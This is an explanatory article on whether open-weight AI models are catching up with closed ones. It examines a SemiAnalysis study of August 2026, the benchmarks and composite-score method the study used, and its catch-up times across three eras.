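# Are open AI models catching up with closed ones? The SemiAnalysis study of August 2026 and the evidence around it

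## Open models, closed models and the question SemiAnalysis asked

Companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, either let anyone download the finished model and run it on their own machines or keep it on private servers and sell access to it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the strongest models have stayed on private servers, and downloadable models have reached the same level some months later. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured that delay over the technology's short history and concluded that it keeps halving. Whether SemiAnalysis is right matters to anyone who buys AI, and much more to anyone who has invested in the companies that sell it.

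### What makes a model open

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and their final values hold much of what the model has learned, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can keep it on a private machine, train it further for a special purpose or rent it out to others. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through the developer's own product or its programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model.

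Running a strong open model takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that its model, with 816 billion parameters, is the first of its class to fit on two high-end desktop computers. Most users therefore rent open models from hosting companies. Meta named seven platforms that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. The commercial difference that matters is that many companies can sell an open model, while a closed one has a single seller or a few chosen by its developer.

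Many people, including SemiAnalysis, call such models "open source", but most developers release less than that term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code that trains and runs the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Volunteers tested existing models against this definition. A handful passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 2 and Mixtral, two of the best-known open models of 2023, failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The situation in 2026 is similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases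 and found none that came with the required information about its training data.

The term "open-weight" avoids this problem. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of these models and calls the term the most precise in use, because it counts any set of weights on the hosting site Hugging Face, whatever the licence and however little the developer discloses about the rest. "Open model" is the short form. The missing data matters when comparing test scores because outsiders usually cannot check whether an open model saw the test questions during training, and they cannot check this for closed models either.

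Models that anyone can download may also carry licence restrictions. Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence with "limited commercial terms". According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can deploy the model in its business, products must display the words "Built with Muse", and every user must accept a list of forbidden uses. Irene Solaiman argued in a 2023 paper that openness should be seen as a gradient that depends partly on licence, running cost and access to data. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) places that paper among the foundations of the subject. To compare the progress of open and closed models, though, it is enough to ask whether a model's weights are public on a given day.

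A model's release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 first and said it would post the weights by 27 July, about ten days after the launch. Measuring to the launch gives a shorter delay than measuring to the release of the weights. Ten days makes little difference to a delay of a year and a half, but it matters more when the delay is only a few months.

In this debate, the frontier means the best performance of any publicly released model at a given date. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so open models trail the best models in existence by more than they trail the frontier. Outsiders mostly cannot measure the difference. At the start of September 2026, closed models held a narrow lead at the frontier. Mozilla counted four closed models at the top of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with four open ones directly below.

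### Who makes the leading open models

Meta did much to popularise open models when it released the first Llama in 2023, and the French company Mistral soon released open models too. Llama 3 put American models ahead in downloads in 2024, but Chinese models took the lead after DeepSeek released V3 and R1 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Lambert and Brand date this change in total downloads to late July 2025. The best Chinese open model had already passed the best American one in quality in December 2024, as measured on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

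Besides DeepSeek and Alibaba, the companies that often rank near the top are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM models. American companies have recently regained ground. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection announced its first model in the same week. Lambert estimated that without those two, more than twenty Chinese open models would have ranked above the best Western one. By early December, the leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places about three months behind the Chinese leader.

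"Open" and "closed" describe models, and a company can make both. OpenAI and Google publish families of open models and keep their most capable systems closed. Meta released Muse Spark Open a few days after it announced Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model.

Moonshot's case shows one reason a company might give away a model that cost so much to build. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies' data centres can serve the model too. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that this amounts to borrowing capacity that others have paid for, and that Moonshot can keep selling its own subscriptions.

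### SemiAnalysis and its article

SemiAnalysis started by covering chips, and its founder, Dylan Patel, built a following with close reporting on the chip maker Nvidia. The firm now covers the whole chain from chip factories to the revenue of AI companies. In a 2026 conference talk, *From Fab To Token*, Jordan Nanos, a member of its technical staff, said the newsletter had 280,000 subscribers and the team had more than 85 people. He said the firm's core business is selling research, though it gives away the results of two testing projects. SemiAnalysis tells job applicants that its clients include large cloud companies, hedge funds and government agencies.

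SemiAnalysis sells a financial model of the AI industry, the *Tokenomics Model*, that is directly relevant to competition between open and closed models. It estimates how much computing capacity each large company has, how much text that capacity can produce, and the resulting revenue and profit. Investors use it to judge which AI businesses will earn a return. Buyers receive it as a spreadsheet with quarterly updates, and it is not included in a newsletter subscription.

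*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Evan Cloutier, Max Kan, Nanos and Patel, appeared in the SemiAnalysis newsletter on 21 August 2026. Anyone can read the method, the results for each period and two caveats that the authors raise about their own work. The forecast, under the heading "The Upcoming Era", is only for paying subscribers. The free text indicates its direction, because the authors promise early on to explain why the trend is less bad for the leading closed laboratories than a reader might expect, but their reasons are behind the paywall.

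SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI revenue, and the article refers readers to its Tokenomics Model more than once. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, though it is less clear which answer would serve that interest. In a piece on Anthropic's finances, SemiAnalysis gave as a realistic base case that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would become the first company worth $6 trillion. A finding that open models are catching up ever faster fits poorly with that view, which is some reason to think SemiAnalysis did not choose the finding to suit it. The tension also gives readers a reason to buy the forecast, and only subscribers can judge how well SemiAnalysis resolves it.

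### The worry behind the question

The fear that free models will ruin the business of selling AI is older than the SemiAnalysis article. In May 2023 someone leaked SemiAnalysis a Google engineer's memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, to investors, is a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo came while volunteers were making rapid progress with Meta's leaked LLaMA model, as Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* recounts. The fear returned in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open model that matched the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's best system at a far lower price. Half a year later, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) recalled in *DeepSeek Debrief* that worry about AI models becoming a commodity had overshadowed the technical achievement.

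A commodity is a good like copper, which buyers choose on price because one supplier's product is as useful as another's. The argument is that if open models are nearly as good as closed ones and cost a fraction as much, AI models become a commodity, and the leading laboratories lose the profit margins that are supposed to pay for their research. Cloutier and colleagues think this argument was stronger in the summer of 2026 than in 2025. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and office tasks that took Anthropic's revenue past $65 billion a year.

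To see where the gap between open and closed models is heading, SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took in each to match the era's first closed model. The time roughly halved with each era, from 19.7 months to 8.5 and then to 4.8.

### A gap in points and a gap in months

The gap between open and closed models can be measured in points or in months, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 on a test in January, and the best closed score then rises by 2 points a month. In July, when the best closed model scores 52, a developer releases an open model that scores 40. The score gap in July is 12 points, and the time gap at the 40-point level is six months.

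Suppose the frontier now speeds up. It reaches 64 the following January and gains 5 points a month from then on. An open model scoring 64 comes out in May, when the best closed model is at 84.

| | Frontier's speed | Open model's score | Best closed score that day | Score gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, first year | 2 points a month | 40 | 52 | 12 points | 6 months |
| May, second year | 5 points a month | 64 | 84 | 20 points | 4 months |

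The open developers have become faster by one measure and have fallen further behind by the other. There is no trick in this. The score gap is just the ground that the frontier has covered since it stood where the open model stands now, so

score gap = time gap × average speed of the frontier over that time.

If the time gap halves, the score gap shrinks only if the frontier is improving less than twice as fast as before. Open models could therefore score further below the best closed model than they used to, even after a halving like the one SemiAnalysis reports.

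Real scores show a similar pattern. Raschka compared models on an Artificial Analysis index that keeps one scale over time. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi's gap was just over half of Ergo's in days (93 against 177) but more than two thirds of it in points (31 against 45), because the frontier had climbed faster in the last three months than in the three before. These speeds are rough, since the frontier moves in jumps as new models are released.

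There are also two ways to count the months. SemiAnalysis starts from a closed model and counts forward to the first open model that matches it, which gives a catch-up time. Raschka starts from an open model and counts back to the first closed model that had its score, which gives a lag at release. In the made-up example, both come to six months in the first year. But if July's open model had scored 44 instead of 40, the catch-up time for January's closed model would still be six months, while the lag at release would be four, because the frontier passed 44 in March. After release, the lag grows by a day for each day without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag started at 64 days, when its weights came out on 4 November.

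Which gap matters depends on the question. The gap in months is roughly how long a laboratory can sell an advance before a free rival arrives. The gap in points is a better guide to what a customer gives up today by taking the cheaper model, and so to what the laboratory can charge. The fear about margins involves both. Months have one practical advantage, because points on different tests can't be compared. SemiAnalysis changes its tests from era to era, so its study can hardly state a trend in anything but months.

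SemiAnalysis chose the tests and starting models behind that trend, so its reliability depends largely on how SemiAnalysis scored them and whether other reasonable choices give the same halving. Outside the study, some indices place all years on one scale and so need no division into eras. One of them, from the research group Epoch AI, fits poorly with the halving. It puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Private benchmarks and government tests use tasks that developers cannot easily train for. Whether open developers can keep up the pace depends partly on how they catch up, including how much they learn from the outputs of closed models. Data on use, prices and revenue can show whether customers treat open and closed models as interchangeable, which is the assumption behind the fear for the laboratories'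 margins.

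## How SemiAnalysis scored the models

### The argument for eras

Cloutier and colleagues call it a mistake to compare four years of models by the simplest method, giving them all the same tests, because a benchmark is only useful for a while. Someone writes it to tell current models apart. If it does that well, developers start training towards it, the leading scores bunch together near the top, and people lose interest and write a harder one. By then the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

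Trivia benchmarks have already been replaced once because models got too good at them. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts. Its best system answered 40% correctly, against about 80% for people, but the paper noted that on earlier datasets the best systems had often come close to human performance within months or a year. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes TriviaQA as saturated and introduces SimpleQA, a harder replacement from OpenAI. GPT-4o and Claude both scored under 50% on it. SemiAnalysis uses TriviaQA for its first era and a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA for its second.

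Programming tests now get replaced much faster. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs it had published eighteen months before, and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that benchmark questions or answers had got into the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety made the same switch because scores on SWE-bench Verified were nearing the maximum. By July Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, one of the tests in the SemiAnalysis study.

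A saturated test can't reliably measure how long open models take to catch up, because once the best closed models score close to 100%, any decent open model appears to match them. A test can also be too hard to separate models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 solved none of the short programming problems in HumanEval, a benchmark the paper introduced. The models of 2023, open or closed, would probably do about as badly on the long programming tasks of 2026. So no single test in the study could have separated models across the whole period.

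This is a good argument for changing the tests, but it doesn't show that there were exactly three eras. Cloutier and colleagues base the eras on their view of how the industry develops. A leading laboratory makes a research advance, releases a much more useful kind of model and jumps ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and copy it. The gap therefore opens at the start of an era and closes during it, and a single trend line through all the years would hide this cycle.

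In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, and describes a move from chat, mathematics and simple code towards complex programming and work by agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. But in April 2026 Lambert placed the field at the "tail end of this first era", whereas SemiAnalysis counts a third era. The boundaries matter because at each one the measurement of how long open developers take to catch up starts again, with a new closed model to match.

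### The early scaling tests

The four tests for 2022–2024 all have short answers. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes about 8,500 of them, written by people and taking two to eight steps each, with 1,000 kept for testing. In one printed example, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party, where three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The correct number left over is 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gets 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. Even a few such errors make the last points on an old benchmark nearly meaningless, because a model's correct answer can be marked wrong.

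HumanEval has 164 Python problems, which the OpenAI team wrote by hand because models had already trained on so much public code. The model writes a small function from a description, and automatic tests check whether the code works. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the result is 12, because programmers count positions from zero.

TriviaQA tests general knowledge. For example, one question requires a model to name the 1961 commando film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). TriviaQA began as a reading test, with documents that contained the answers, but researchers later used it to test what a model can recall unaided.

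MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 academic fields, from science to the humanities. It is a harder version of an older test, MMLU. Each question has ten possible answers instead of four, so guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. The change also spread out the models' scores, with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on the new test, according to *MMLU-Pro* (2024).

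SemiAnalysis partly chose its tests in hindsight, although each test is supposed to belong to its era. Cloutier and colleagues list MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks that defined the frontier in mid-2023, when Meta was about to release Llama 2, but MMLU-Pro appeared only in June 2024. In 2023 people used MMLU. MMLU-Pro is probably the better test, since it separates models more clearly and Llama 2 can't have trained on it.

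### The reasoning tests

The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in physics, chemistry and biology. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the test was made. In the larger set it comes from, skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that two experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts only 19 biology questions among the 198. Researchers often avoid reprinting the questions to keep them out of training data.

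AIME 2026 is that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. One of the easier problems from the 2024 contest gives two numbers x and y, both greater than 1, such that x·log_x(y) = 10 and 4y·log_y(x) = 10, and asks for xy. Since log_x(y) and log_y(x) multiply to 1, multiplying the equations gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. Students took the 2026 contest after SemiAnalysis's third era had begun, so the models of 2024 and 2025 could not have been trained on its questions.

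SimpleQA Verified tests models on obscure facts, which they must recall without a search engine. In one question, the model must name the well-known drummer behind a fish-taco restaurant that opened in Norco, California, in 2004 (Travis Barker). Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) made the test by cutting OpenAI's 4,326 questions down to 1,000, removing wrong answers and repetition (the original had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded). Among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. All three are closed models, so this selection slightly disadvantages closed models of that generation in comparisons with open ones.

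Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from specialists in many disciplines. In one published sample, the model has to state how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Cloutier and colleagues admit that the exam has many known faults, but they kept it because it was one of the defining tests of its time and had no close substitute.

### The agentic tests

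The tests for the third era give the model a job to do. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent receives a written instruction and a computer that it controls by typing commands. The 89 tasks include compiling programs, training small models and configuring systems. A script checks the result of each task.

Version 2.1 repaired faults in 28 of the previous version's 89 tasks. In one task, the instructions specified one database language but the checking script expected another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* reports that, across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking (the rank correlation was 0.958). This is reassuring for a study of catch-up times, which depend on which model scores higher, though models with close scores can still swap places.

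*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests research by having an agent answer 830 questions by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. It is based on an earlier benchmark that used the live web, where results change and nobody can repeat a test exactly. In one question from the earlier benchmark, the agent must identify a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, got help from selfless ascetics, is known for humour and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. The score depends a good deal on the search tool. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a search by meaning, so a fair comparison has to give every model the same search tool.

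In τ³-banking, the agent works in customer service at an invented bank, and a second AI model plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules among 698 documents and then change the right entries in the bank's database. It passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet wants to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models in March 2026, and the best result over the 97 tasks was about 25.5%. Giving the models the relevant documents raised the best result only to about 40%, so most of the difficulty is in applying the rules.

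DeepSWE, a benchmark from the training-data company Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks in 91 real open-source projects. One task is to extend ABS, a small programming language, so that its users can take every second or third item from a list. Datacurve says the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, but an agent may use any design that behaves correctly. Contributors wrote the tasks for the benchmark, so no finished solution exists online to copy.

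Cloutier and colleagues consider SWE-bench Pro as popular and as flawed as Humanity's Last Exam, but in this case a close substitute was available, so they used DeepSWE instead. Datacurve's own audit of SWE-bench Pro supports their criticism, finding that the automatic checks passed 8% of wrong solutions and failed 25% of correct ones.

Datacurve makes the rival test, though, and its figures measure how often the checks disagreed with an AI judge, which can itself be wrong. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk for the company, James Shi (2026) also concedes that the test includes too little bug-hunting and tidying of old code, which take up much of a programmer's time.

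### Running the tests

SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, using software from Prime Intellect. The remaining scores came from Artificial Analysis and Datacurve's public DeepSWE leaderboard. SemiAnalysis says it followed the outside testers' rules when it put its own results in the same chart as theirs.

For open models, the team tried to recreate the conditions at release, using the hardware and serving software of the time and each developer's recommended settings. Serving software improves after a model's release, so testing an old model with today's software could show abilities that its first users never saw. For closed models, the team used fixed versions through the developers' APIs so that unannounced updates could not change the results. The two procedures are not quite equivalent, because developers retire old versions of closed models, and the oldest version still available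 may be later than the one that launched.

Prime Intellect also trains and releases open models. Florian Brand, who works there and co-wrote *The ATOM Report* with Lambert, helped SemiAnalysis choose the benchmarks and models, set up the tests and check the results. Few people know open models better, but his company benefits when they look strong. Any bias is more likely to come from the choice of tests and models than from the scoring, which is mostly automatic. Cloutier and colleagues say they chose benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity", and that picking the best open or closed model at a given moment is subjective. When experts disagreed about which model was best, the team tested both.

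Scores on the agentic tests also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from OpenAI's own harness to a neutral one lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by as much as 29.9 points. More generous limits on each task closed the gap, so the neutral harness mainly made the model slower.

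All the models on the DeepSWE leaderboard use the same simple harness, and Epoch AI notes that running out of time counts as a failure. Using a common harness makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out part of what Anthropic and OpenAI customers pay for. Cloutier and colleagues themselves argue that the combination of model and harness is what counts in the agentic era.

### From four results to one score

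SemiAnalysis combines the four results for each era into a composite score. It sets the best result in the era to 100, scales the other models' results to match and takes a plain average. Written out, with s for the model's score on each test and b for the best score that any model in the era achieved on it, this implies

composite = ¼ × (100 × s₁/b₁ + 100 × s₂/b₂ + 100 × s₃/b₃ + 100 × s₄/b₄).

A model gets a composite of 100 only if it has the best score on all four tests.

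The scaling stops an easy test, on which every model scores high, from outweighing a hard one. But one extra point on a test adds 25/b to the composite, where b is the best score on that test, so a point counts for more when the best score is low. Suppose the best scores are 25.5% on τ³-banking, as in March 2026, and 70% on DeepSWE, which GPT-5.5 had reached when *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* appeared. Although the tests nominally have equal weight, a point on τ³-banking then adds 0.98 to the composite, nearly three times the 0.36 that a point on DeepSWE adds.

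These weights change whenever a new model sets a record. In a made-up example with two tests, model X scores 80 on the first and 4 on the second, while model Y scores 70 and 6.

| | First test | Second test | Composite when the best scores are 90 and 10 | Composite when the best scores are 90 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 4 | 64.4 | 47.8 |
| Model Y | 70 | 6 | 68.9 | 43.9 |

When the best scores on the two tests are 90 and 10, Y is ahead in the composite, because its two-point lead on the second test counts for 10 points and X's ten-point lead on the first counts for only 5.6. If a third model then scores 60 on the second test, Y's lead there counts for only 1.7 points. X moves ahead of Y, although neither model's test scores have changed.

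If X is a closed model and Y an open one, Y no longer counts as having caught up once the third model appears. The catch-up time would then run until a later open model passed X. This is a particular concern for the ongoing agentic era, because each new record can reorder the models behind it.

The problem arises only when each model beats the other on some tests. If an open model does at least as well as the closed one on all four, it stays level or ahead whatever the best scores are. SemiAnalysis could have avoided the problem by fixing the scale once, or by multiplying the four scores together and taking the fourth root. With the fourth root, dividing by the best score changes every model's result by the same proportion, so the order can't change. But a model that scored zero on one test would then score zero overall, however well it did on the others.

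### Points from different eras

Cloutier and colleagues compare a gap of 12.1 points at the start of the reasoning era with one of 35.8 points at the start of the era before. The two gaps are not on the same scale, because the tests and the scores that count as 100 changed between the eras. A model that knows nothing can also score about 25% on GPQA-Diamond by guessing, but close to zero on GSM8K, so a test with few answer options leaves less room for gaps to appear.

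The gap at the start of an era also looks smaller the more the best score rises later in that era. Suppose that at the start a closed model scores 20 on every test and an open one scores 10. If the best score by the end of the era is 25, their composites are 80 and 40, a gap of 40 points. If the best score is 80, their composites are 25 and 12.5, a gap of 12.5 points.

Catch-up times avoid this problem because they depend only on which model has the higher composite and when it came out. They can still change when a new record changes the models' ranking.

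## What the study found in each era

### Early scaling

In the first era, laboratories improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. The closed model to match was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the original ChatGPT. Cloutier and colleagues give it a composite score of 75.7. They consider Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in July 2023, the first open model to come anywhere near the frontier. It scored 39.9, which is 35.8 points lower.

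GPT-3.5 Turbo was no longer the best closed model by then, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Llama 2 therefore trailed the frontier by more than 35.8 points. Later in the article, Cloutier and colleagues mistakenly describe the gap at the start of this era as the one between Llama-2-70B and GPT-4. The 35.8 points are the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 75.7 and Llama-2-70B's 39.9.

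In December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, and the model uses only some of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). By the software company Druva's count, Mixtral had 46.7 billion parameters and used 12.9 billion of them per token, so it was much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Kimi K3 takes the idea further, using about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Mixtral raised hopes of an open model at GPT-4's level, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept OpenAI ahead.

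Open models passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 86. With 405 billion parameters, it was nearly six times the size of Llama-2-70B. SemiAnalysis puts the catch-up time at 19.7 months, which matches the time between ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and Llama-3.1-405B's release on 23 July 2024. But GPT-3.5 Turbo only went on sale to developers on 1 March 2023, just under 17 months before Llama-3.1-405B's release. Llama-3.1-405B also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by ten points, so a weaker open model may have matched it earlier.

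By the end of 2024, open models had almost caught the last closed model of this era. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 95.5, and DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December. Cloutier and colleagues count this as a match, although V3 was 1.4 points short. V3 came a little over seven months after GPT-4o, a shorter lag than the 8.5 months they report for the next era. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, also came close to GPT-4o, with less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B.

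According to Cloutier and colleagues, the frontier hardly rose above GPT-4 that year because OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, and had put its effort into a different kind of model. This made it easier for open developers to catch up. The tests may also hide some progress, since GSM8K, a quarter of the composite, was saturated by September 2024, as OpenAI noted in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, where Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead of GPT-4 in the first half of 2024. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on that benchmark, and the first to do so was again Llama-3.1-405B.

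### Reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Llama-3.1-405B. Earlier models usually began their answer straight away, but the o1 models first write out a long chain of thought, in which they can break a problem into steps, correct a mistake or try another approach. People had known since 2022 that models often did better on hard problems if the request included the words "think step by step". Willison suggests in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

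OpenAI trained the habit into the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever led to good results. The model improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. A laboratory could now get better answers by using more computing power on each question, as well as by training a larger model.

The effect on mathematics was large. On the 2024 AIME contest, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on the first attempt, o1-preview solved 45%, and the finished o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%. People who compared anonymous answers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

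Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that scored 12.1 points below o1. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. Investors sold AI shares heavily, though the market soon recovered.

Cloutier and colleagues treat the 12.1 points as the gap at the start of the era, but it was the gap when R1 came out, about four months later. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, no open model could reason at a comparable level, so the initial gap was probably wider. The first era's 35.8 points have the same problem, because Llama 2 arrived more than seven months after ChatGPT. Both figures show how far behind the first serious open rival was when it appeared, after open developers had already had some time to catch up.

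In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without a long chain of thought. Cloutier and colleagues blame it for ending the momentum that R1 had given open models. Meanwhile, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 raised the frontier. On 28 May DeepSeek released R1-0528, a revised version of R1, which scored 78 and closed the original gap to o1. This was 8.5 months after o1-preview and about four months after R1.

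It is unclear which model R1-0528 had to match. SemiAnalysis counts the 8.5 months from the release of o1-preview, but OpenAI has since retired that model from its API, and one of the era's four tests is a 2026 mathematics contest. The score may therefore belong to the finished o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. If so, SemiAnalysis counted from a date almost three months before the tested model's release.

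### Agents

Anthropic published its scores on the reasoning benchmarks like everyone else but never competed for first place on them. It focused on turning Claude into a programming agent. Agents had attracted attention before, notably when the start-up Cognition demonstrated Devin in March 2024. Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic's Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025, as the first product to get the combination of model and harness right.

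They start counting half a year later, with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. According to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Google had taken the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI had taken it the next day with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Choosing either of those models instead would move the starting date by less than a week, but it could change the score that an open model had to match.

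OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December and scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Cloutier and colleagues still start the agentic era with Opus 4.5, because most experts do and because they found it more reliable. In their view, GPT-5.2's higher score did not make it better to use. They also say that Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, was crude at the time and that side projects such as web browsers distracted OpenAI.

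Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives an example of how a test can miss what users value. In a simulated airline's customer service, a passenger with a basic economy ticket wants to change flights. The rules forbid this, and the benchmark's correct answer is to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the cabin first, which the rules allowed, and then changing the flights. The passenger would have got what he wanted at a higher price, but the benchmark counted the answer as a failure. Anthropic also reports that managing the agent's memory and tools better and adding helper agents raised the model's score on a research test by almost 15 percentage points. This supports the view that the harness matters a great deal, though both examples come from the company selling the model.

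SemiAnalysis uses expert opinion to choose the model that starts an era, but test results to decide when open models have caught up. This has a drawback. If Opus 4.5 opened the era because it was more useful than its scores showed, an open model that only matches those scores may not have caught up with what made it important.

By test results, the catch-up was quick, taking 4.8 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026 with a composite score of 56.3. K2.6 could work unattended for long periods. *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot's announcement of the model, describes a demonstration in which it spent over 12 hours rewriting the software that runs a small language model on a Mac. It used its tools more than 4,000 times and raised the small model's speed from about 15 to 193 tokens a second.

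Moonshot's own figures suggest that the match does not depend on SemiAnalysis's choice of tests. They show K2.6 at least close to Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, in programming and somewhat weaker in office work. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, K2.6 scored 66.7%, compared with 65.4% for Opus 4.6 and 50.8% for Moonshot's previous model. K2.6 also led on SWE-bench Pro, by 58.6% to 53.4%. It scored 27.9% to Opus 4.6's 33% on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work that includes investment banking.

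GPT-5.2 scored higher and stayed ahead for longer, until Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed it after 6 months with a composite score of 72.4, about 16 points above K2.6. SemiAnalysis dates the release of GLM-5.2's weights to 16 June 2026, eight weeks after K2.6. Z.ai had concentrated its training on long programming jobs and enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 200,000 tokens to a million. GLM-5.2 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.5% for GLM-5.1.

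Closed models had also improved, and by June Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.8 on one test of large engineering projects but scored only half as high as Opus on another with even longer tasks. Both results come from Z.ai's announcement, and neither comparison includes Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models.

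### The cycle and the pace of releases

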